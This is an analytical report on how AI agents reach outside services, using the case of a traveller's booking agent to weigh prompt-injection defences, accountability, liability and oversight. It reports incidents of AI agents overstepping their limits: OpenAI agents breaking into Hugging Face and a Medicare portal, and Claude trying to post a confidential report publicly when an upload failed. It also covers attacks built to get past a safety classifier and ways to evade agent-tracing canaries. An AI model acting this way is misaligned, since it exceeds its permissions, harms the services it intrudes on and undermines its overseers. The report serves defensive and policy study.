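When one company has access to many others' accounts, thieves who steal that access can take data from many businesses at once, as happened in August 2025. Businesses had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. From about 8 to 18 August, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens associated with Drift to copy large amounts of data from many of these businesses, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google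 advisory by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). CyberScoop reported that Larsen put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700.

The thieves searched the copied Salesforce records for passwords and keys to other systems, and used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

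Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, which helped end the access, but Salesforce could not retrieve the data already taken. The advisory does not attribute the incident to prompt injection, and a conventional integration that stored the same tokens would have posed the same risk. An agent provider may store tokens for every service its users connect, which makes it an attractive target even if its agent resists malicious text well. Tokens that expire quickly and grant only limited access would reduce the loss.

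### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is for the agent to ask for approval before risky steps. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent may search the web and use private information, but a person must confirm every reservation or payment. The agent can visit only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself. Ana's agent could then find a flight on its own and ask her before it paid or wrote to the hotel.

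This takes her attention, and a task stalls if she is asleep when the fare drops. Meta cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some background tasks won't fit the rule. Companies also have commercial reasons to interrupt users less. In 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent for several paid plans, so the agent asks for permission less often. No study cited here measures how many tasks people abandon because of approval requests.

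Another approach separates reading from acting. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and it returns only the values the plan calls for. A stranger's email could then give Ana's agent a false booking reference, but it couldn't add a payment to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

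Some of these drawbacks are hard to avoid. The airline's cancellation email may contain instructions that Ana wants followed, such as which page to use for free rebooking, but under a strict separation the agent treats them like any other untrusted text. A developer also has to build designs like this into the agent, so, as Willison points out, they don't protect someone who has assembled her own mixture of tools.

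The third approach tracks where data came from. Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with the website's address, keeps the label when the agent summarises or rewrites the data, and requires the user's approval before the agent writes the data to a different site. In their tests, unapproved leaks fell to zero, tasks took 2–6% longer, and there was no statistically significant drop in the agent's performance.

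SOPGuard is the most promising result of the three, but its success depends on how the user answers its requests. Every data flow needed for Ana's trip goes from one site to another, so she would get at least four requests, and a fifth caused by an attacker might look much the same. SOPGuard also labels two addresses belonging to one company as different sites, so even moving data between the hotel's own pages could trigger a warning.

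Software that tries to recognise malicious text requires the least effort from the user. Vendors often claim that it catches 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. *WebTrap* (2026), a study of attacks that redirect a browser agent in the middle of a task, found that most of the defences it tested either failed or reduced the attack but made the agent less usable. For example, an agent that stops whenever it detects something suspicious is safe from the attacker but doesn't book Ana's flight.

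A bank or airline may require confirmation for its own transactions, but the agent provider has to install the other defences, because its software combines data from different services. An airline can't add SOPGuard to a customer's agent. It can only refuse agents that lack such protection, if it has a way to check.

### Blocking and the browser

Supporters of access reply that if a service refuses to offer agents an official route, users may instead let the agent work in a browser where they have already signed in, or hand over their passwords. The service then loses the control that scopes gave it. Mitchell and colleagues, who are more cautious about access, describe the same danger. They point out that an agent operating ordinary screens can delete files or use a stored credit card without setting off any warning.

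The available evidence supports parts of this reply. Comet's visits to LinkedIn and Amazon showed that a prohibition doesn't stop everyone. A successful attacker can also do more with a signed-in session than with a token that only allows reading bookings. New America makes the related point that all-or-nothing permissions force users to choose between sharing too much and getting little use from the agent.

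It is less clear that browser agents are easier to trick. In the competition, attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools (4.8%) than against those that operated a screen (3.1%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, and the tool and screen agents faced different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show which kind is safer. Astrix's survey of MCP servers also showed that official access doesn't guarantee careful handling of credentials.

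These sources also do not test the central claim that blocking agents causes people to share passwords or use a signed-in browser when they would otherwise have chosen an official route. People who send agents to Amazon may just find the browser convenient. A service could test the claim by opening a narrow route for agents, such as one that lets them search for flights and hold a seat but not pay, and counting how many users stop sending agents through the browser.

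## Whether an action can be traced to someone who must answer for it

An agent can cost Ana money even when nobody attacks it. Suppose she asks for a refundable seat to Lisbon for at most €300, because her meeting may be rescheduled. The airline lists a Light fare at €240 and a Flex fare at €290, with a note beneath the two prices that Flex tickets are refundable. Her agent thinks the note refers to the Light fare and buys a Light ticket. That evening her client cancels the meeting, and the airline refuses a refund.

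The agent had a valid token whose scope covered buying tickets, and the price was under her limit, so ordinary permission checks would have allowed the purchase.

### What accountability requires

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how several disciplines use the word "accountability". It cites a review that found 113 distinct conceptions in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. Most still share a core of explanation, questioning and judgment. The judgment may lead to a penalty, compensation, a correction of the error, or a change that prevents a repeat.

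Discussions of AI agents often use the same word for four separate matters.

| Question | Answer in Ana's case | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Her travel agent software | An identifier that the airline can verify |
| What did it do, and with whose permission? | It bought a Light fare with Ana's permission | Signed requests and token records |
| Why did it do that? | It matched the refund line to the wrong fare | The provider's record of the page and the model's output |
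| Who bears the €240? | Disputed | Law or contract |

A protocol can identify the agent and attribute the purchase to it, because both are facts about messages between computers. It can carry an explanation, but it can't make a company give an honest one, and it can't determine who loses the €240. Cranefield and Oren note that research on responsibility similarly separates the question of who caused a failure from the question of who should pay for it.

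They want software agents themselves to account for their actions and to demand the same of others. In their invented earthquake scenario, a human operator asks a delivery robot why supplies came late, learns that a rule stopped it from requesting a new map, and changes the rule. This works well for explaining errors and preventing repeats. Penalties are harder, since a fine has no effect on software with no money of its own. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, therefore wants every agent to have a named person or team that is liable for it, as he writes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*.

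### What each party can see

Six parties would hold some record of Ana's afternoon. How much they keep varies, so the table shows what is typical.

| Party | What its records would show | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her request, the agent's report, the airline's confirmation | The page as the agent read it |
| Agent provider | Her instruction, the agent's steps and perhaps screenshots | The airline's own copy of the page |
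| Model developer | The text that entered and left the model, under the provider's account | Whether the purchase went through |
| Airline | The fare, the time, and a token or browser session | Her instruction to buy a refundable seat |
| Payment firm | The amount, the airline and any approval she gave | Usually, the fare conditions |
| Hotel's agent | A request to move her stay | Everything about the ticket |

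If the agent worked in Ana's signed-in browser, the airline cannot tell whether she or the agent acted. Kalyanasundaram points out that every log then shows the agent's actions as the user's own.

The trail also breaks between the airline and the model developer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a service sees what an agent did but not which model account was behind it, while the developer sees the account but not the agent's actions outside the model. When agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The two companies found the link only when their separate investigations connected.

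Chocron and colleagues propose to close this gap with a canary, which is distinctive text that an authorised investigator places where the agent will read it. The model developer then searches its logs for that text within a narrow time window to find the account. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator didn't try to evade it. For operators who rewrite incoming text to remove such markers, they use signals in the meaning of the content, which are hard to remove without spoiling the agent's task. An airline may already produce something similar unintentionally, because its confirmation page shows a booking reference that the agent probably reads. The method works only if the developer keeps logs and cooperates, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware.

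Ana already knows who provides her agent, so her difficulty is getting an explanation. The most useful evidence would be the page as it looked at the time of purchase. It would show whether her agent misread a clear refund line or whether the line would have misled a person too, in which case she has a complaint against the airline. But neither company may have kept the page. Perplexity, for example, told a court that it deletes such material within 30 days. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its choice.

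### Agent identifiers

An identifier that worked at every service would help an investigator match these records, but existing API tokens don't identify an agent from one service to the next. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that combines a unique string with information such as the provider's name, safety certificates or past incidents. The ID would refer to one instance of an AI system, roughly a single user's session, because an attacker may hijack one session of a product and leave the others alone. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

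Someone could alter an ID on its way to the airline, forge one in a provider's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing encryption, digital signatures and content-labelling standards could address these attacks. The airline must also trust whoever issued the ID, and cryptography can't show that the issuer is honest.

They recommend limited experiments in areas such as payments, where a service might slow down agents without an ID but should still admit them. In the talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan also imagines platforms using anti-bot software to block every agent that lacks a valid ID, though he calls enforcement an open question. Blocking would give providers a strong reason to adopt IDs, but it would also shut out people who run their own agents unless IDs were cheap and easy to get.

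### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is less ambitious and closer to general use. It lets a website check which service signed a request, instead of trusting a label that anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The agent provider creates a private key, keeps it secret, and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
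2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the website and the address of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The website applies its own rules, for example a rate limit for all traffic from that address.

A valid signature proves only that someone who holds the key signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

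The signature may not show what the agent bought either. At minimum, it covers the airline's name but not the page or the content of the request, so anyone who copies it can send the same airline different requests until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. To tie her agent firmly to the purchase of a Light fare, the provider would also have to sign two optional items, the page address and a digest (a short code computed from the request's content).

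Signing also works poorly for an agent that runs on Ana's laptop. If the provider put its private key into the browser it distributes, any user could extract it. The provider could instead give each laptop its own key, but that key would identify one person on every site she visited. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals for this reason.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. An IETF working group had adopted their draft by September 2026, but it is not yet a standard. Akamai, which filters traffic for large websites, already checks these signatures and lets its customers allow, delay, challenge or block the agents behind them, according to its *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. OpenAI has documented since 2025 that its ChatGPT agent signs its requests. There seems to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed.

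A bot can behave badly even when a site knows who sent it. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces regular checks on whether bots with a verified identity obey robots.txt and respond properly when a site tells them they have sent too many requests. This comes closer to accountability than identification alone, because someone also judges the bot's conduct. But these checks would not detect an error such as Ana's agent buying the wrong fare.

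### Signed payment mandates

The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol, AP2, can serve as evidence after a purchase as well as limit it beforehand. In the version that Google published in September 2025, a purchase with Ana present would go roughly like this:

1. Her agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs the contents and price of the cart.
2. Her phone or laptop shows her the cart and, once she approves it, signs the cart mandate with a key that only she can use.
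3. A separate payment mandate informs the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.
4. The parties keep the signed records in case of a dispute.

If Ana expects to be asleep, the intent mandate that she signs beforehand takes the place of her approval.

These records could help either side. If Ana approved a cart marked "Light, non-refundable", the airline has good evidence against her. If she had signed an instruction to buy only refundable seats, anyone could compare it with the cart and see that the agent had gone wrong, even without knowing why. The comparison works only if both documents mention refunds. If her instruction were just "Lisbon, up to €300", the mistaken purchase would look correct.

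More than 60 organisations backed AP2 when Google announced it. Visa has its own Trusted Agent Protocol, and Akamai says it is working with Visa to authenticate shopping agents. Akamai is also working with Skyfire and Experian on "Know Your Agent" checks, which link an agent to the person it represents. These announcements come from companies that sell the systems, and they don't show how many purchases carry a signed mandate.

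### Proving permission without naming the user

Tracing would be easiest if every request named the user, but then each airline would know who Ana was when she compared fares. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different parties, so that only a public authority, for example, could see a user's identity. They acknowledge that anyone who learns it can pass it on.

In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which runs an identity system based on eye scans, proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes their example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. The framework would let websites hold individual clients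 accountable without requiring every user to reveal who they are.

According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), websites can already use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, so it can let a website recognise a returning user without learning her name. If the provider gives her the same code everywhere, websites can combine their records about her, which weakens her privacy. Using a different code for each website makes this harder, but it also stops an airline from using the code to recognise a fraudster whom another airline has banned.

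To support the anonymous proof of authorisation that Pattison and colleagues want, the agent provider could keep a record linking each proof to its user and reveal it only under a court order. This would work well for reading public pages. It matters less for Ana's ticket, because the airline needs the passenger's name anyway. Anonymous proof would therefore reduce accountability only slightly where privacy matters most, and purchases, where users most need a way to complain, already involve names. But the provider would still know every website Ana visited.

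Both sponsors of the framework could profit from it, since Cloudflare sells tools for filtering bots and Tools for Humanity offers proof that an account belongs to a real person. Rijo notes that the coalition behind the proposal hasn't named its members.

### What MCP, A2A and ACP cannot express

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined whether five protocols let a group of agents make decisions together under agreed rules. They drew six requirements from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and business standards. The five protocols include MCP, A2A and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which is for structured negotiation between agents.

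| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing participants | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberation: structured challenge and reply | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent: keeping minority views on record | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human escalation: rules for sending a decision to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent |
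| Audit and replay: a tamper-evident log of the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent |

Escalation and audit matter to Ana, but most of the other requirements don't, because her agent has no other agents to vote with. MCP lets a server ask the user a question, but Kang and Diponegoro rate escalation as absent because the protocol has no rule for when a decision must go to a person. A rule that sent unclear refund terms to Ana might have saved her €240. A2A has an optional extension that gives related requests a common identifier, which helps an investigator find them but doesn't prevent anyone from altering the logs.

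Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that they assessed the specifications as of June 2026, that a "partial" rating involves judgment, and that their requirements come from Western organisational theory. They rated only what the protocols themselves define, though a company can build voting or secure logs on top of any of them. MCP's partial rating for audit rested partly on sessions, which the July 2026 version removed.

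### Who bears the loss

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, notes that technical proposals like those of Chan and South bind an agent to a user or deployer. The legal consequences of that link still have to be decided.

The airline can probably hold Ana to her ticket. In US common law, only a person can be an agent, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if no person reviews the contract. The act lets an individual undo an error she makes while dealing with a company's software if the software gave her no chance to correct the error. It's unclear whether this covers an error by Ana's own AI agent, and she would usually lose the claim if the airline's site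 had shown a confirmation page.

Her case would be stronger if the airline knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer who benefited had known. It found that he hadn't known of any mistake by the other side, and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. Those programs followed fixed rules, so the case is an imperfect guide to agents that choose their own steps. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 includes an optional rule that prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the party knew, or should have known, that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected the action. The rule applies only in countries that enact it.

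Card protections, like open banking refunds, depend mainly on whether the buyer authorised the payment. US law, for example, limits a cardholder's loss when someone without authority uses her card. Ana let her agent pay, but she could argue that her permission covered only refundable seats. A signed intent mandate would strengthen that argument, though courts don't seem to have tested it. Cancellation rights don't help much either. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases excludes passenger transport. The US rule that lets travellers cancel within 24 hours of booking covers only bookings made at least a week before departure, and Ana's flight is the next day.

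The remaining party is the company that provides her agent. If the company agreed to act for her and under her control, it could be her agent in the legal sense, though the software can't be. It would then owe her duties of care and obedience. Providers' terms usually try to limit such claims. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For a customer paying $20 a month, the cap would reach $240 after a year, and the customer would still have to prove that OpenAI was liable.

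European consumer law can strike out unfair terms of this sort. If a digital service is defective, EU rules entitle the customer to a repair, a lower price or cancellation of the contract, but they leave compensation for a wasted ticket to national law. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not purely financial losses like Ana's. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously, but a customer there still has to show that the company was at fault.

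No court seems to have decided who pays when a consumer's own agent buys the wrong thing. The best-known ruling on a travel chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a platform agent. A Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Ana would have a similar claim if the airline's assistant had told her that the Light fare was refundable, but she probably doesn't have one because her own agent made the mistake.

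Public expectations appear to differ from this. Biometric Update reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, in which 65% would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. The survey asked about fraud, so people might judge an honest misreading differently.

### Does "accessing" a service make the user responsible?

In August 2026, the appeals court in the Amazon case treated the user as the one who accesses the shop. A provider might cite this to argue that its customers must also bear the cost of an agent's mistakes.

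The conclusion doesn't follow, because the judges were interpreting an anti-hacking law. They read it narrowly partly because it is also a criminal law, and that reason doesn't apply to a dispute over a €240 ticket. Ana is probably bound to the airline anyway, because she used software to buy from it.

A customer who is bound to the airline can still claim against her agent's provider. Similarly, a driver whose brakes fail may have to compensate the person she hits, but can then seek the money from the manufacturer. Calling an agent a tool supports the same kind of claim, since toolmakers can be liable for defects. Many agent providers also have more control than a brake manufacturer, because their servers determine each click while the customer is using the product.

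The provider can reply that Ana chose to rely on the agent and could have asked to confirm every purchase. This reply would be strong if she had given a vague instruction or switched off confirmations after a clear warning, but it is weak here because she asked for a refundable seat and the agent bought a different one. Ana can do little to improve how the agent reads fare tables, while the provider can fix the problem for all its customers at once. That is a good reason for the provider to bear at least part of the loss, though current law doesn't clearly require it. A provider could voluntarily promise to refund purchases that contradict a recorded instruction, up to a stated amount.

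## Who can watch and stop an agent that no single service sees whole

A refund comes after the loss, but someone who watches an agent closely enough can sometimes stop it before the money is gone. On a single platform, it is clear who that should be. When an airline's own booking assistant changes a flight, the airline has a record of every step and can suspend the assistant and restore the old booking.

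Now suppose Ana's agent does things in the wrong order. It gets the hotel's agent to move her stay by one night and then tries to buy the flight, but her bank declines the card. The hotel has a routine change on its records and the airline has an abandoned purchase. Neither looks like a problem, but Ana has given up her room and has no flight. Her agent's provider may be the only company with both facts, and even the provider can't see how the hotel's agent made the change. If Ana runs the agent on her own laptop with tools from several companies, perhaps no company has the whole record.

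### Four possible overseers

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can stop | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her request, any approval prompts, the agent's report | Any step the agent asks about; all access, if she revokes it everywhere | Wants the task done, and may not bear the harm to others |
| Agent provider | Usually every step its own agent takes | Its agent, on all services at once | Sells the agent and may have to pay for its mistakes |
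| Service | Only what happens on its own systems | The agent's access to that service | May run a competing agent or want to keep customers from leaving |
| Public authority | Public data and whatever companies report | Companies' conduct, through orders and penalties, where the law allows | May want to attract AI companies or hide its own failures |

The provider can see the most of what the agent does and stop it fastest, but it has reasons not to monitor it closely. Marro and Torr warn that closed agents may favour services that have commercial arrangements with the developer. They want each agent to keep a log that users can read, showing which services it considered and how it chose between them. If the log is accurate, it would help Ana find out why her agent chose one airline over another.

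A service sees only part of what an agent is doing, so it can cause harm by trying to stop the agent. If the airline blocks Ana's agent as suspicious just after the hotel has moved her stay, she is in the same position as when the bank declined her card.

### How closely users check

Most of the evidence on user approval comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

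An experiment gives a better idea of whether people read the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

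These testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A shell command is also harder to judge than "Pay €290 to this airline". Anthropic published the results to justify asking users less often. Ana might well do better, at least for the first few requests. The decline over a session is more worrying for her, because an agent that works on five services has many reasons to ask.

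Many users choose to see fewer approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Marro and Torr cite, described a related problem in which people who go from operating a system to monitoring it become less able to step in when it fails.

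Users do reject some requests, including 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole job. Some may prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they read plans. Ana's agent could show her one page with the flight, refund terms, price and hotel change, listing the steps in the order it intends to take them. She would have a fair chance of noticing that the hotel change came first. If the fare rose halfway through, the agent would need to show her a new plan.

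### Checking each action before it happens

Marro and Torr propose three layers of control that depend less on the user's attention:

1. A signed permission document states which addresses the agent may call, how it may use data, how often it may act and whether it may delegate.
2. A policy checker compares each action with this document before the agent carries it out. The checker blocks a violation or refers it to someone who can decide.
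3. A final layer halts the agent, or reverses what it has done, when monitoring detects behaviour outside the policy.

The delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed could serve as the first layer. Marro and Torr consider the second layer the main challenge, because the checker must be fast and rarely raise a false alarm. If Ana's trip takes 40 harmless actions and the checker wrongly stops 1% of such actions, the chance that it will interrupt her needlessly at least once is about one in three (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

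Anthropic's auto mode is a working check of this general kind, although it uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, instead of a signed document. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding their judgment would barely have improved the result. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

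In one case at Anthropic's offices, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. The public site's operator would have had no way to know that the report was confidential.

The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the product. The classifier let through about one dangerous command in nine. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and users did much worse than the classifier in the experiment. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't separate real dangers from false alarms. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto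 mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for several paid plans, though its published tests concern coding.

Checkers also handle some of Ana's limits better than others. A rule such as "no more than €300" only requires comparing two numbers. To enforce "refundable seats only", the checker may have to read the same fare page that misled her agent, and it could make the same mistake. The airline could prevent this by stating the refund terms in a standard data field. A checker that the agent provider runs could also enforce an order of steps that neither the hotel nor the airline can check alone, such as confirming the flight before moving the hotel booking.

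### Why rollback fails across services

Marro and Torr think the checker is harder to build than the rollback layer. That is plausible inside one company, where an operator can undo the agent's changes by restoring an earlier copy of the database. Rollback looks harder across several companies, because each controls its own records and may already have acted on them. By the time Ana's provider notices the declined card, the hotel may have sold her original night to another guest. To give it back to her, the hotel would have to take the room from someone who had no part in the mistake.

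Her agent can still try to compensate for its actions, such as by cancelling a ticket or asking for another room. Database researchers developed this approach in the 1980s for long transactions that a system can't simply reverse. But the other company has to agree, and it may charge a fee. Compensation also does little about disclosed information. If the agent has sent the hotel a note about Ana's medical appointment, a second message can't make the clerk forget it.

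Halting an agent is easier than reversing its actions. The provider can stop its own software at once, but the hotel's agent may keep working on the task it received. A2A lets the calling agent request cancellation, but the receiving agent can reply that it is too late. Tokens the hotel's agent has obtained may also remain valid for a while. If the provider halts Ana's agent after the hotel change but before the flight purchase, the halt leaves her without a flight.

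It is better to plan for failure before the agent acts. Ana's agent could hold a seat, ask the hotel whether it can move her stay, and pay only after both have agreed. This works only if the airline offers holds and the hotel can answer without changing the booking. If a service offers neither, the agent should ask Ana before the first step it can't undo.

### Monitoring payment tools in the UK

A public authority normally can't read an agent provider's logs, but it can watch which tools developers publish. Stein's count of MCP tools was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, under a collaboration between the Bank of England and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

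The monitor tracked public MCP servers that can make payments. A language model grouped them by how much autonomy they give an agent, and six human reviewers agreed with it 83% of the time. Stein found rapid growth in the number of these servers and a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency. Regulators worry about such payments because they may escape oversight and are harder to reverse.

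Regulators can get some warning of what agents will be able to do by watching the tools that developers publish. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its Claude app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. A regulator watching GitHub would have had four to eight months to prepare before the feature reached ordinary users. This is only one example, and many published tools presumably never reach ordinary users.

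Like the wider tool count, the monitor doesn't cover private tools and can't show what people use a public tool for. It also misses payments that agents make with general-purpose tools. If Ana's agent types her card number into an airline's website, the monitor counts only a browser tool. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

The monitor is therefore more useful for deciding where a regulator should ask questions than for finding an agent that has gone wrong. Stein suggests following up with interviews and usage data, and eventually measuring agents' share of all transactions and whether their payments cluster in time. Banks and payment firms hold that information, so the authorities would need their cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

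### Two intrusions in 2026

Two incidents show how long others may wait for information that an AI company holds. In both, agents that OpenAI was running itself gained unauthorised access. These agents were not using shared protocols on a user's behalf, so the incidents are evidence about detection and notice, not about the safety of MCP or A2A.

The first involved a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme:

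- **18 June:** An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal (it was already 19 June in Australia).
- **11 August:** OpenAI discovered the access, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the vulnerability.
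- **24 September:** The government announced the incident.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

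In the second incident, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face learned of the intrusion without relying on OpenAI, whereas the Australian government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion they suffered.

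OpenAI discovered the Medicare access only because of the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that after the attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of test and training runs for misaligned activity, meaning behaviour its developers hadn't intended. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to tell the agency. A provider may hold a complete record of an agent's actions for weeks before anyone looks at the relevant part.

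### What incident reports and stop signals would require

A reporting deadline would mainly have shortened the 30 days after OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely to shorten the 54 days before that.

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendation doesn't itself impose a duty to report, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would require a proper way of notifying incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties".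 Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which should encourage them to report.

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to a Czech trade report, Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In the United States, Senator Warner has proposed a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, that would set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. A voluntary system is least likely to capture incidents that a company would rather keep quiet.

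Reports to a government wouldn't necessarily reach the other services that an agent uses. If an attacker takes over Ana's agent on one website, the hotel needs to know within minutes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues, proposes incident reporting as one of its shared systems. To warn each other directly, services would first need an agent identifier that they all recognise. Each would also need a contact point that a person or software monitors at all hours. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to a public tip mailbox that staff checked once a day.

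A signal that makes other services stop an agent needs further safeguards. The recipient must be able to verify who sent it, since a shop could otherwise disable a competitor's agent with a false alarm. The sender must also specify whether to stop one user's session, one version of the software, or everything the provider runs. Someone must be able to lift the stop and answer for a mistaken one. Even an accurate signal can reveal private information, because the hotel learns which other company Ana was dealing with.

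Parts of such a system already exist, such as the Shared Signals Framework, and others are under discussion. If the FTC deregistered a provider under the AI AGENT Act, the provider's agents would lose access to the interfaces of every large platform the bill covers. This would affect all of the provider's customers, including some in the middle of a trip. An identifier for each session would make it possible to stop a single session instead.

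Companies can agree to notify each other of incidents without waiting for legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to cover security, logging and incident notification in their contracts with agent suppliers. A hotel chain can ask for these terms when it buys an agent for its guests, but it usually has no contract with the provider of a guest's own agent.

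## Whether shared protocols end lock-in or move it to agent providers

A hotel has little power over the provider of a guest's agent, but the guest can switch to another agent. The more she would lose by switching, the less the provider has to worry that she will. Supporters of open access expect agents to make it easier to leave a mail company or a shop. Critics reply that the agent itself may then become hard to leave.

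### Switching costs, network effects and multi-homing

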